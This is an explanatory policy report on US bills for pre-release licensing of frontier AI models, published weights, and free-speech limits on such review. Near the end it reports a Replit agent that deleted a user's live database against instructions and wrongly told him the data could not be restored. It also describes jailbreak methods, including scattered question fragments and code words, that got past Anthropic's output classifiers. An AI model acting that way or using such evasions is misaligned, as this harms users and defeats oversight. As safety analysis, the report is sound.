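| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October, under revision | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | The department persuades a federal judge |

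Independent verification organizations are private auditing firms. In the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license them and the developers would pay them.

None of these proposals is law. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but AP reports that Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

### Which models and dangers count

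The July version of the FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later substantial modification, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would have been exempt, because its training would have used less than a tenth of that many operations even if the chips had run at their full rated speed throughout.

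A developer can easily count the operations used to train a model and can estimate the number before training starts. But the count becomes a worse guide to danger as training methods improve, and a model distilled from a stronger one can acquire some of the stronger model's abilities with far less computing.

The July bill also treats developers differently depending on their size. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, only companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a verification organization for continuing assessment. This would spare start-ups a large expense, but it would also let a start-up publish a model as dangerous as Larch without this assessment.

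Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would look for AI abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to MeriTalk.

Anthropic's list is shorter. Under its proposal, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a near-term, foreseeable danger that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost over $1 billion. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

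The July FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained a large enough model, which could include a foreign company with American customers, such as one in Hangzhou. An American order might stop that company from serving those customers, but it would be very hard to enforce against a file posted in China. Gottheimer's separate China FIREWALL Act would restrict buyers instead, by keeping Chinese open-weight models off government devices and stopping agencies from buying software that relies on them. That could protect government computers from a flawed model, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading one.

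### Who has to prove what

Test results are usually inconclusive, so much depends on whether a proposal allows release when a model's safety is uncertain. Under the MONITOR Act, uncertainty would count against the developer, because it could not release a model without approval. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a similar rule for high-risk systems, which would have to be shown to be safe in isolated government facilities, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

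Anthropic's draft puts the burden on the government. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the Commerce Department would have to make a detailed case to a court, separate from anything an evaluator had reported. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of allowing the release.

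In the worked example, if Larch fails the fair review, it has a one-in-four chance of being dangerous, and publishing it has an expected value of −17.5. A licensing authority could refuse to license it. A judge who required proof that Larch was more likely dangerous than safe would have to let the company publish, even though publication would be expected to do society more harm than good. A judge who required only a real chance of disaster might stop it. Under Anthropic's draft, the result would depend heavily on how certain a risk must be before a court calls it foreseeable.

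Anthropic said within days of the leak that it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). On November 30, Amodei published an outline for legislation that includes independent testing and government authority to block models deemed unsafe. He also wants developers to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The outline seems to give the government more power than the October draft did, though much depends on whether the government would still need a judge's permission.

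The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", after which the developer could seek administrative review and a limited form of court review, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This order suits published weights better than requiring the government to win in court first, since the company may publish the weights before the judge rules. If the secretary is wrong, the company loses some time but can publish after winning its appeal.

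### What happens when the deadline passes

Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could extend that by another 30. If the government didn't finish on time, the developer could release the model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a similar deadline in a proposed framework for testing by CAISI. It concludes that such a requirement constrains developers only to the extent that the agency has the capacity to carry it out.

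Suppose an agency can review four models a month and developers submit six. If developers can release a model unless the agency objects, two models a month go out without a completed review. The agency could try to examine all six by testing each less thoroughly, but then it would miss more dangers.

In the worked example, a perfect review adds 11 to the expected value of a release. If the agency finishes only two thirds of its reviews, the average gain falls to about 6.7, partly because developers whose reviews are unfinished have waited without any benefit. The real loss could be larger because the most capable models probably take the longest to test, so their reviews would be the most likely to miss the deadline. A developer could also use up the review period by answering questions slowly, unless the law pauses the deadline while the agency waits for answers.

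If the agency's silence counts as refusal, the two extra models each month join a queue. After six months 12 models are waiting, and the next to arrive will wait three months for review. If it would have been useful for only a year, the delay removes a quarter of its benefit. The agency would be blocking safe models for months without having decided that they were dangerous, and officials could stop a release by leaving the model unreviewed.

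American drug law has used both rules. Under the 1938 law, a drug company could start selling if the FDA did not object within 60 days. In September 1960 the agency gave an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, to a new reviewer, Frances Kelsey. She repeatedly found the evidence incomplete, and each time the company had to submit more and the 60 days began again. Doctors abroad then linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962. Congress changed the law that year to require the FDA's positive approval for a new drug.

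Kelsey's success shows that a deadline can leave time for a careful review if the reviewer decides when an application is complete. But it depended on one stubborn official, and the evidence she was waiting for came from countries where the drug was already doing patients terrible harm. A reviewer of unpublished weights can't count on similar evidence, because nobody else has the model yet.

### Larch under two of the proposals

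Suppose Larch counts as a covered model under the American AI Security Act. The company gives the NSA access to Larch, along with information about its training, its safety tests and the plan to publish it. The NSA fine-tunes Larch to remove its refusals and finds on day 28 that it can guide a beginner through several steps of making a nerve agent. The NSA extends its review, and on day 55 it recommends either removing Larch's chemistry knowledge or keeping the model hosted. The company generally has to carry out the recommendations before it can deploy the model, so it can't publish the original weights.

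If the NSA had finished on day 62, the warning could have come after the company published them.

The bill also requires another review when a developer deploys a model it has substantially modified. Once Larch is public, strangers will make most of the modifications, and few will submit their versions to the NSA.

Under Anthropic's draft, an outside evaluator would assess Larch first. The Commerce Department would have no grounds to go to court over the nerve agents, because the draft's three sources of risk do not include chemical weapons. It might have grounds if the company had trained Larch on viruses instead.

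Suppose the evaluator also finds that Larch can break into power companies' networks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, the evaluator would have 72 hours to tell the department, which would then have to take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington. No other agency could suspend the model. The judge would have to consider the hospital's interest in running Larch on its own machines, and Larch's developer might bring its own experts to dispute the tests.

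All this could take weeks, and the company might publish the model in the meantime. So within days, before the judge had heard the full case, the department would need a temporary order freezing the release. The delay would matter less for a hosted model, since the judge could still order it switched off after six weeks.

### Standards for a release that nobody can recall

None of the main differences Hashim and colleagues identify among the three bills concerns whether a release can be recalled. The bills' standards for blocking a release still affect hosted and open-weight models very differently. The emergency power in the July FRONTIER Act applies to "imminent" risks. The emergency power in the SAFE AI Act applies when a model poses "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*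 (2026). Anthropic's draft requires a near-term risk.

Such wording makes sense for a hosted model, because officials can wait until the danger is close and then order the developer to turn the model off. If the developer plans to release the weights, officials need to act before publication, when the danger may still be two years away. Someone may need that long to assemble the right training data or equipment, or new tools may make the model more capable in the meantime. A company could truthfully argue that Larch posed no imminent risk on the day of publication, and an order issued once the risk became imminent would achieve very little.

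Two of the proposals could avoid this problem. The SAFE AI Act would also let the commerce secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and the MONITOR Act would require approval in any case. Under either act, a reviewer could consider what people might do with a modified copy over several years, if the detailed standards allowed it.

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act may contain the most direct rule about recall. It would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their AI systems, according to Crowell & Moring. A company that has published Larch can shut down its own service but not copies that other people run. The bill would in effect forbid open weights if those copies still count as the company's system. Otherwise, the company could escape the duty by giving the model away, which would defeat the purpose of a law about keeping control.

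A better rule might base the deadline on how much harm a mistake could do. If the agency ran out of time, the company could host Larch but not publish it. Most users would then have access to the model, and the agency's decision on whether to allow publication would still matter. To keep the review from continuing indefinitely, the law could require officials to give written reasons for each further delay and let the company challenge them.

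None of the three Commerce bills would override stronger state laws, which also creates a problem for published weights. A company can roughly limit a hosted model to 49 states, but copies of published weights would reach the 50th within minutes. So if states could block publication, the strictest one with power over the developer might decide for the whole country. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft meant to avoid such conflicts by overriding state AI laws while giving Washington the power to block unsafe models. Overriding state laws would make a weak federal reviewer more dangerous, because no state could make up for its mistakes.

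### Whether anyone could do the testing

CAISI's budget is $15 million, a small fraction of what it costs to train one leading model. Sexton argues that it needs at least $100 million a year, whether it does the testing itself or oversees private auditors.

Money alone may not be enough for a government tester. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. The tester therefore has to compete for staff with the companies it tests, and it usually can't match their pay.

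Private auditors could hire faster, and their distance from the White House might protect them from political pressure. But Gottheimer says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. An auditor who doesn't know which nerve agent recipes are secret will find it hard to tell whether Larch has revealed one.

Auditors paid by developers also have a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicts they would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Licensing, as in the FRONTIER Act, should help keep out the worst auditors, but licensed auditors would still have a reason to please the developers who hire them.

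The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. This could also ease the deadline problem, because an evaluator who had followed Larch through training would already know the model when the company applied to release it. It would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which somebody could steal.

But most of that bill would not take effect for 18 months. Open models have recently trailed the best hosted ones at hacking by four to seven months. If that gap holds, people could download models as good at hacking as today's best hosted ones about a year before the main rules applied. The commerce secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but the agency would have to use them before it had its new standards and perhaps before it had hired the evaluators.

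### Cars, drugs and aircraft

Sexton's main argument for mandatory review is that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. Amodei has made a similar comparison with aviation.

Cars are a poor example of licensing, because American carmakers certify for themselves that new cars meet federal safety standards, and no official has to approve them before sale. The government tests some cars afterward and can order a recall. That is closer to how it treats hosted AI models now than to licensing, and it relies on recalls, which are impossible once a model's weights are published.

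Aircraft designs need approval before the planes enter service. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, after Boeing's own employees had done much of the checking on the agency's behalf. Two of the planes crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the fleet in March 2019 for about 20 months while Boeing fixed the design.

Approving the aircraft was a mistake, but grounding it still prevented further crashes. An agency that mistakenly approved the release of Larch's weights could not recall them. The comparison therefore supports a stricter check for open weights than for aircraft, if the possible harm is as large. It also counts against leaving the check to people who work for the developer.

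Drugs also resemble AI models in that some of their dangers appear only after millions of people have used them. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, after a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The withdrawal came far too late for many patients, but it stopped new prescriptions.

Both comparisons have a weakness that helps opponents of licensing. The FDA approves a drug after trials that measure what happens to patients, and aviation engineers can load a wing until it breaks. Reviewers of AI models mostly rely on indirect tests, such as quizzes about safe biology. A drug also stays the same after approval, while anyone can alter a model by fine-tuning its published weights. A single law could give an agency the FDA's powers, but the agency would lack the kind of evidence that makes those powers work reasonably well.

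### Objections to a blocking power

Large companies might use a licensing system to keep out smaller ones. The opinion newsletter compares this to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months, so the shortage has the same effect as a ban. It cites reports that OpenAI's lobbyists support provisions of the FRONTIER Act. That might show that OpenAI expects to benefit from the cost of compliance, or only that it prefers predictable rules to unexpected government letters. The bill's tiers partly address the objection by exempting smaller companies from the most expensive audits, and government auditors would check each year whether there are enough assessors. A fairer exemption would depend on how capable the model is, because a company's size is a poor guide to what a stranger could do with its weights.

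Critics also worry that the rules will soon be out of date. Congress could let an agency revise the standards, as the SAFE AI Act would, but this gives officials more discretion. Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. This would leave officials less room to misuse their power, but they would need a new act of Congress to add any new kind of danger to the rules, including chemical weapons.

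The June letter to Anthropic makes the risk of political misuse hard to dismiss. A president could block a critic's model and approve a friend's. Sexton says OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had abilities similar to Fable 5's but was treated very differently, although the government may have had reasons it didn't publish. He replies that the government already has a veto in practice, so a statute could make it fairer by requiring consistent tests and published explanations. The statute would improve on private letters only if officials used it instead of their export powers, which they might keep. Developers could also challenge a block as a limit on speech.

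The strongest safeguards against misuse of the power to block a release tend to make that power slower to use. Requiring approval from an independent court is a good check on a vindictive official, but a careless developer can publish during the delay. For model weights, a sensible compromise might be a short order that takes effect at once and expires unless a court or independent panel confirms it. Officials could then act before publication when an order was justified, and a politically motivated order would delay the developer by a few weeks.

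Finally, a block keeps researchers from studying the model. Hosting and vetted access reduce this loss, but unvetted university groups still get no access. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, has proposed releasing weights on a schedule after independent evaluation. Researchers would then know roughly when to expect a model, and defenders would have a date to prepare for. Companies would also find it harder to present a commercial decision to withhold weights as a safety measure.

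The value of such a schedule depends on whether a bad evaluation can change it. If Larch's weights are released after 12 months whatever the evaluator finds, the delay allows time to fix software vulnerabilities but doesn't reduce the risk from nerve agents. If the evaluator can postpone the release, the plan becomes a form of licensing and raises the same arguments about deadlines and proof. For most models, however, the evaluator would probably find nothing serious, and a fixed date would protect researchers from repeated delays by a reviewer or company.

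## Whether review before release violates free speech

A developer that needed permission to publish a model could challenge that requirement in court, mainly under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech or of the press. American courts allow some punishment for harmful speech but very rarely let the government stop speech beforehand, a practice lawyers call prior restraint. Requiring a license to publish a model's weights would be a prior restraint if publishing weights is speech.

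### Why courts prefer to punish later

A jury can make someone who publishes a libel pay damages, but only after readers have seen the words and the victim has proved the case. Under a permit system, everyone has to submit their work before publishing it, including people who have done nothing wrong. The public never sees what the censor refuses, so it cannot judge whether the refusal was fair.

The leading decision on such systems is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman, who owned a theater in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censorship board. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland* describes it as an unobjectionable French film about the Irish revolution, which Freedman chose to test the law. Maryland admitted that it would have licensed the film but convicted him anyway.

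The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It reasoned that because "the censor's business is to censor", a censor may care less about free expression than an independent court does. Maryland's highest court had overturned the board in all three reported appeals. That is a small sample, and exhibitors probably appealed only when they expected to win, but the record still suggests the board banned too much.

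Maryland could still require people to submit every film, but only under three conditions:

1. The censor has to prove that the film is not protected speech.
2. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either license the film or go to court to stop it. Until the court rules, any ban can only preserve the status quo, and only briefly.
3. The courts must reach a final decision promptly.

Maryland's law met none of them. The board had no deadline, and an exhibitor who disagreed had to sue. In one case the first court ruling took four months and the final one took six. In 1968, in *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack*, the U.S. Supreme Court found that 50 to 57 days was too long for Chicago's censors to take before going to court.

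### The exceptions, and the hydrogen bomb article

In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court overturned an order that had shut down a Minneapolis newspaper for its attacks on local officials. The Court said the government could stop publication only in exceptional cases, such as when it would reveal the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime.

In 1971, the Nixon administration tried to use a national security exception to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled against it six to three. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Courts and lawyers often treat his words as the standard. Under that standard, irreparable harm justifies stopping publication only if it is also nearly certain, direct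 and immediate.

In 1979, the government stopped *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, from printing an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The article's writer said he had used public sources. A federal judge, Robert Warren, ordered the magazine not to publish after comparing the two mistakes he could make. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war, after which nobody would have any rights left to exercise.

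About six months later, another Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The government dropped the case and *The Progressive* published its article, so no higher court decided whether Warren had been right. His order bound only one publisher, and another released the information. Similarly, if one developer holds back a model, another may release a comparable one. Warren's fear looks exaggerated because the disclosure led to no known disaster, but he had to rule without knowing that.

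### Whether weights are speech

In the 1990s the US government required a license to export strong encryption software, and it treated posting such software online as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper about it. The State Department refused permission for both.

Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court agreed that his source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was speech. The judges compared it to the equations mathematicians use to express ideas, and found that the licensing rules lacked the safeguards *Freedman* requires. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but they never ruled. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, reports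 that the State Department settled. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* reports instead that regulators loosened the rules and the case later ended on a technicality.

Other appeals courts reached similar conclusions about code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, though judges may consider what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did.

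Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks these cases do not protect weights in general. Programmers write source code partly for each other, whereas weights are mainly instructions for a machine, and even a skilled engineer cannot read a list of billions of numbers. People can learn from studying weights, but that is true of almost anything. Rozenshtein borrows an example from another law professor, Orin Kerr: a padlock is not speech, even though handing one over may be the best way to teach someone how it works.

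Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, likewise conclude that distributing weights is conduct. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, compares weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The *Bernstein* panel declined to rule on object code. Mark thinks the First Amendment probably protects the human-readable code used to train and run a model. The group that published the paper calls it a starting point on a subject outside the group's expertise.

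The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represented Bernstein, disagrees. It argues that restricting AI models raises the same constitutional concerns as restricting encryption did, and that people need access to these tools to express themselves.

Rozenshtein concedes that weights resemble scientific data, which the First Amendment may protect even though the raw numbers mean little to a reader. This helps the argument that releasing weights is protected speech. He replies that people mainly use weights to run models. Most people do, but a laboratory comparing two versions of Larch to find out how it stores its refusals is studying the numbers themselves.

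He also accepts that people may have a right to use AI models, just as the government could not ban a video game. In 2024 he answered that most users rely on hosted models and do not need the weights. This answer doesn't apply to a hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside company.

Publishing weights therefore seems to be mainly conduct and partly speech. A court that agreed would next ask whether the law was meant to control the conduct or the speech.

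### What each answer means for a license

Courts test laws that affect speech at different levels of strictness, which they call levels of scrutiny.

| How a court sees the license | What the government must show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| It regulates conduct only | A reasonable connection to a legitimate purpose | Survives a speech challenge easily |
| It regulates what weights can do and affects speech as a side effect | An important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech, and little unnecessary burden on speech (intermediate scrutiny) | Probably survives if it covers only dangerous models |
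| It regulates what a model says | A compelling purpose and a law written narrowly to serve it (strict scrutiny), plus the *Freedman* safeguards | Usually fails |

Courts seem most likely to apply intermediate scrutiny to a license based on dangerous abilities. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* predicts that courts would uphold a ban on distributing models with hazardous abilities, since they have repeatedly upheld similar restrictions on source code, which is far more expressive than weights. Mark gives the example of an engineer prosecuted for exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor. The court rejected his argument that code is speech.

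But that was a prosecution after the fact, and *Corley* concerned an order against a particular publisher. Such cases are good evidence that the government may restrict dangerous software, but weaker evidence that it may require every developer to ask permission before release.

The tests could lead a court to apply strict scrutiny. An official has to read Larch's output about nerve agents to find out whether it can help someone make one, and a court might call that regulating content. The government would answer that it is worried about the nerve agent, not about any idea in the output.

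Mark thinks a narrow law could survive even strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups, even in resolving conflict peacefully, without proof that an attack was imminent. An open-weight model could similarly give dangerous people help they lack. However, the law in *Holder* punished people who worked with particular groups and left them free to speak independently, and publishing weights to everybody is more like independent speech.

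The *Freedman* safeguards might not apply if licensing decisions were not based on content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city could require permits for large events in its parks without providing all three safeguards, because the permits did not depend on what anyone planned to say. The city still needed clear standards and court review.

A refusal based on a model's opinions would be the hardest for officials to defend. *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (Sunstein, 2024) distinguishes restrictions on a viewpoint from restrictions on a subject and from those that ignore content. Refusing to license Larch because it criticized the president would be a viewpoint restriction, the kind courts treat most harshly.

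### Whether a model's answers are speech

People can read Larch's answers but not its weights, so the answers raise a different question. In *AI + 1A*, written for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects AI outputs.

One free speech argument rests on the right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans send in a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold concludes that readers have a right to information whatever its source, even if no person wrote it.

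The other is editorial control. Newspapers choose what to print, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Court treated a social media company's decisions about what to show in its feeds as similar choices. Barthold argues that AI companies make similar choices when they select training data and decide what a model should refuse.

In 2025, a federal judge in Florida rejected a free speech argument for dismissing a lawsuit against Character.AI, whose chatbot had talked with a teenager before his suicide. She ruled early in the case, partly because she doubted that the chatbot's words reflected any human's expressive choice. The case later settled. Barthold replies that the First Amendment protects Jackson Pollock's paintings even though he did not know where every drop of paint would land.

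Salib (2024) disagrees with Barthold, arguing that AI outputs are nobody's protected speech because no one with First Amendment rights is communicating through them. The editorial argument is weakest for the outputs that matter most to a safety reviewer. An answer about nerve agents is hardly the company's editorial choice if the company trained Larch to refuse such questions and a user gets around that training.

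The argument from listeners' rights avoids this weakness because it doesn't depend on there being a speaker. But *Lawfare* argues that the Supreme Court often applies a less demanding test, such as intermediate scrutiny, when a rule on outputs affects listeners.

Requiring a license to release weights could affect listeners' rights even if the weights are not speech. Barthold points to *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Court reasoned that a heavy burden on a bookseller would reduce what the public could read. Refusing to let the company publish Larch could similarly deprive people of Larch's answers. If the company could still host Larch, most people would lose little, so a law that restricts only downloads should be easier to defend than one that blocks both downloads and hosting.

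### What courts have not decided

As of early December 2026, no court has decided whether publishing model weights is speech, or whether the government may require a license to publish them. The Supreme Court has also not decided whether source code or AI outputs are speech.

Legion LegalTech's lawsuit over the June order to Anthropic did not settle the free speech question. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) lists claims that the order violated three laws, on exports, emergency powers and how agencies make decisions, but no free speech claim. Legion dropped the case after the government withdrew the order, according to Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026).

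A California case could affect weaker forms of review, in which developers only have to disclose information. A state law requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, argues that this forces it to speak. In March a judge refused to suspend the law but applied intermediate scrutiny, a stricter test than courts have traditionally used for factual disclosures (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026, *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*). The company appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports concern that a broad ruling could threaten other states' rules on disclosing AI risks.

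Sokhansanj and Arnold advise lawmakers to ask for facts rather than opinions, because the appeals court hearing the case has blocked a law that required online services to give opinions about risks to children. By that reasoning, a rule requiring the company to publish Larch's test scores would be more likely to survive a legal challenge than one requiring it to publish a judgment about how dangerous Larch is.

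Two other lawsuits have produced no reported ruling. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the group Protect Democracy sued in September for records of the White House's framework for reviewing models. If that framework became a binding permit system for speech, secret criteria would be hard to reconcile with the requirement for clear standards. In November, four nonprofits sued to halt frontier AI development, according to *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026). A court order stopping publication could raise the same speech questions as a license.

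### Whether permanence helps the government

The Supreme Court allowed newspapers to print the Pentagon Papers even though publication could not be undone. Nearly all publication is irreversible in this way, so if irreversibility alone justified requiring a permit, the government could require one for every book.

A court gave permanence more weight when it had to decide what should happen during a lawsuit. In *Defense Distributed v. Department of State* (2016), a company wanted to post designs for 3D-printed guns while it challenged the export rules that stopped it. The Fifth Circuit refused to allow this, by two votes to one. It reasoned that waiting would deprive the company of its rights only for a time if it later won, whereas files posted during the case would stay online forever even if it lost. The court did not decide whether the rules were constitutional. Its reasoning supports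 a short freeze on publishing Larch, which *Freedman* also allows, much more than a final ban.

Delay can also do permanent damage. In *Freedman*, the Court recognized that an exhibitor might win only after the best time to show the film had passed. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion similarly complained that it could not regain the competitive ground it lost while its access to Anthropic's models was suspended.

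The government's better argument is that punishment after release is a weak remedy. Courts can let people publish first partly because the law can deal with much of the harm afterward. That is much less true when a stranger makes a toxin with a downloaded model. Public criticism, which can counter a misleading article, cannot undo a poisoning. The Second Circuit observed in *Corley* that a program can act immediately, whereas a recipe does nothing until somebody understands and follows it. A model can also help people who could not have followed the recipe themselves. This argument applies to very few models, and it depends on what they can do as well as on whether anyone can recall them.

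Even these arguments would probably fail under Stewart's standard. In the worked example, a Larch that failed a fair review had only a one-in-four chance of being dangerous, and the harm might take years to appear, so the government could not show that damage was nearly certain or immediate. To defend a license, it would have to persuade the court that it was regulating what the model can do and that Stewart's standard did not apply.

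### A license for Larch under the film rules

Suppose a new law requires the company to get a license before publishing Larch's weights but lets it host Larch in the meantime. The table shows how the law's main features would probably fare if a court decided that the *Freedman* safeguards applied.

| Feature of the law | Result under *Freedman* | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The company must submit Larch before publishing it | Passes, if the other safeguards are in place | Nothing |
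| The company must prove that Larch is safe | Fails | Make the agency prove the danger |
| The agency has 60 days to decide | Probably fails, since 57 was too many for films | Set a shorter limit, or start the review earlier |
| The agency's silence counts as a refusal | Fails | Make the agency grant the license or go to court |
| A refusal stands unless the company sues and wins | Fails | Allow a brief freeze while a judge decides |
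| Appeals follow the ordinary court timetable | Fails | Set deadlines for a final ruling |

Among the current proposals, Anthropic's draft comes closer to these rules than the MONITOR Act does. The draft would require the government to persuade a judge, while the MONITOR Act would make developers wait for approval.

The 60 days might be defensible if the company had to submit Larch well before it planned to publish the weights. The *Freedman* opinion suggested this arrangement for films, since theaters schedule them long in advance. A developer that hosts a model before publishing its weights could start the review the day hosting begins, and officials could finish without delaying the planned release.

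The burden of proof is harder to adapt. Maryland's censors could try to prove that a film was obscene, which is a recognized category of unprotected speech, but no such category exists for AI models. Congress would have to say what the agency must prove. If the agency had to prove that publishing Larch would cause a disaster, it would almost always lose. It could more easily prove that Larch has a particular ability, such as guiding a beginner through making a nerve agent, because testers can measure that.

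The evidence might have to stay secret, because a public hearing on how Larch helps poisoners would reveal some of the information the license was meant to keep from spreading. In the case against *The Progressive*, the government filed part of its evidence in secret. A law could let lawyers with security clearances challenge such evidence on the company's behalf, but without help from the engineers who built Larch, they might struggle to show that a test was wrong.

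## Checking outputs and actions before they reach other people

Reviewing a model before release does not check what it does afterward. Suppose the company keeps Larch on its own servers, and a customer uses it as an agent. On Monday Larch pays an invoice, emails a patient's test results, posts an image on a public page and deletes an old database. The company can switch Larch off on Tuesday, but by then a fraudster may have withdrawn the money, a stranger may have read the results and other people may have saved the image.

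A customer can restore a deleted database if someone kept a backup. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor, although he had told it not to change anything. The agent wrongly told him that nobody could restore the data, but he got it back.

Tests before release can estimate how often Larch makes mistakes, but not which later acts will be mistakes. If Larch gets one act in 10,000 wrong and carries out a million a day, it makes 100 mistakes a day. Whether an act is lawful also depends on facts that may not exist when reviewers test the model. Paying a supplier €12,000 is fine if the customer owes the money, but not if someone forged the invoice.

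### Screening answers as the model writes them

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for one kind of check made before text takes effect, a classifier that sorts text into allowed and forbidden. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built it. The researchers wrote a set of rules, which they call a constitution, listing what the model may do (such as explaining high-school chemistry) and what it may not (such as purifying restricted chemicals). A model then wrote example requests and answers for each rule, and the researchers added versions translated or disguised in the ways attackers use. They trained two classifiers on these examples.

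One classifier reads the user's request, and another reads the answer as the main model writes it, estimating after each token how likely the full answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the service stops the answer. By then the user may have read the beginning, so the classifier has to be quick as well as accurate. During testing, a fault in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

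With the classifiers, the system refused more than 95 percent of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safeguards), up from 14 percent. It also refused an extra 0.38 percent of real users' requests and used 23.7 percent more computing power. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that someone in a later public contest found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most forbidden questions in a subject.

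*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around the original system. An attacker could scatter pieces of a question through computer code and ask the model to put them together. An attacker could also tell the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals, so that a classifier reading only the answer would see something like a recipe. Both tricks can make the model less capable. A model's score on a hard science test fell from 74 percent to 49 percent under one similar attack and to 32 percent under another.

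The successor checks each answer together with the request. To save money, it first screens every exchange with a probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity. The probe passes about 5.5 percent of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. This adds about 1 percent to the computing cost.

In a month of real traffic to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 model, the new system flagged 0.05 percent of queries. Some of those may have been harmful, so the rate of false refusals could be lower. Paid testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design, but one discovery is too few to give a precise rate. Experts outside the paid program also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version that had no probe, so paid testing can miss what a determined specialist would find.

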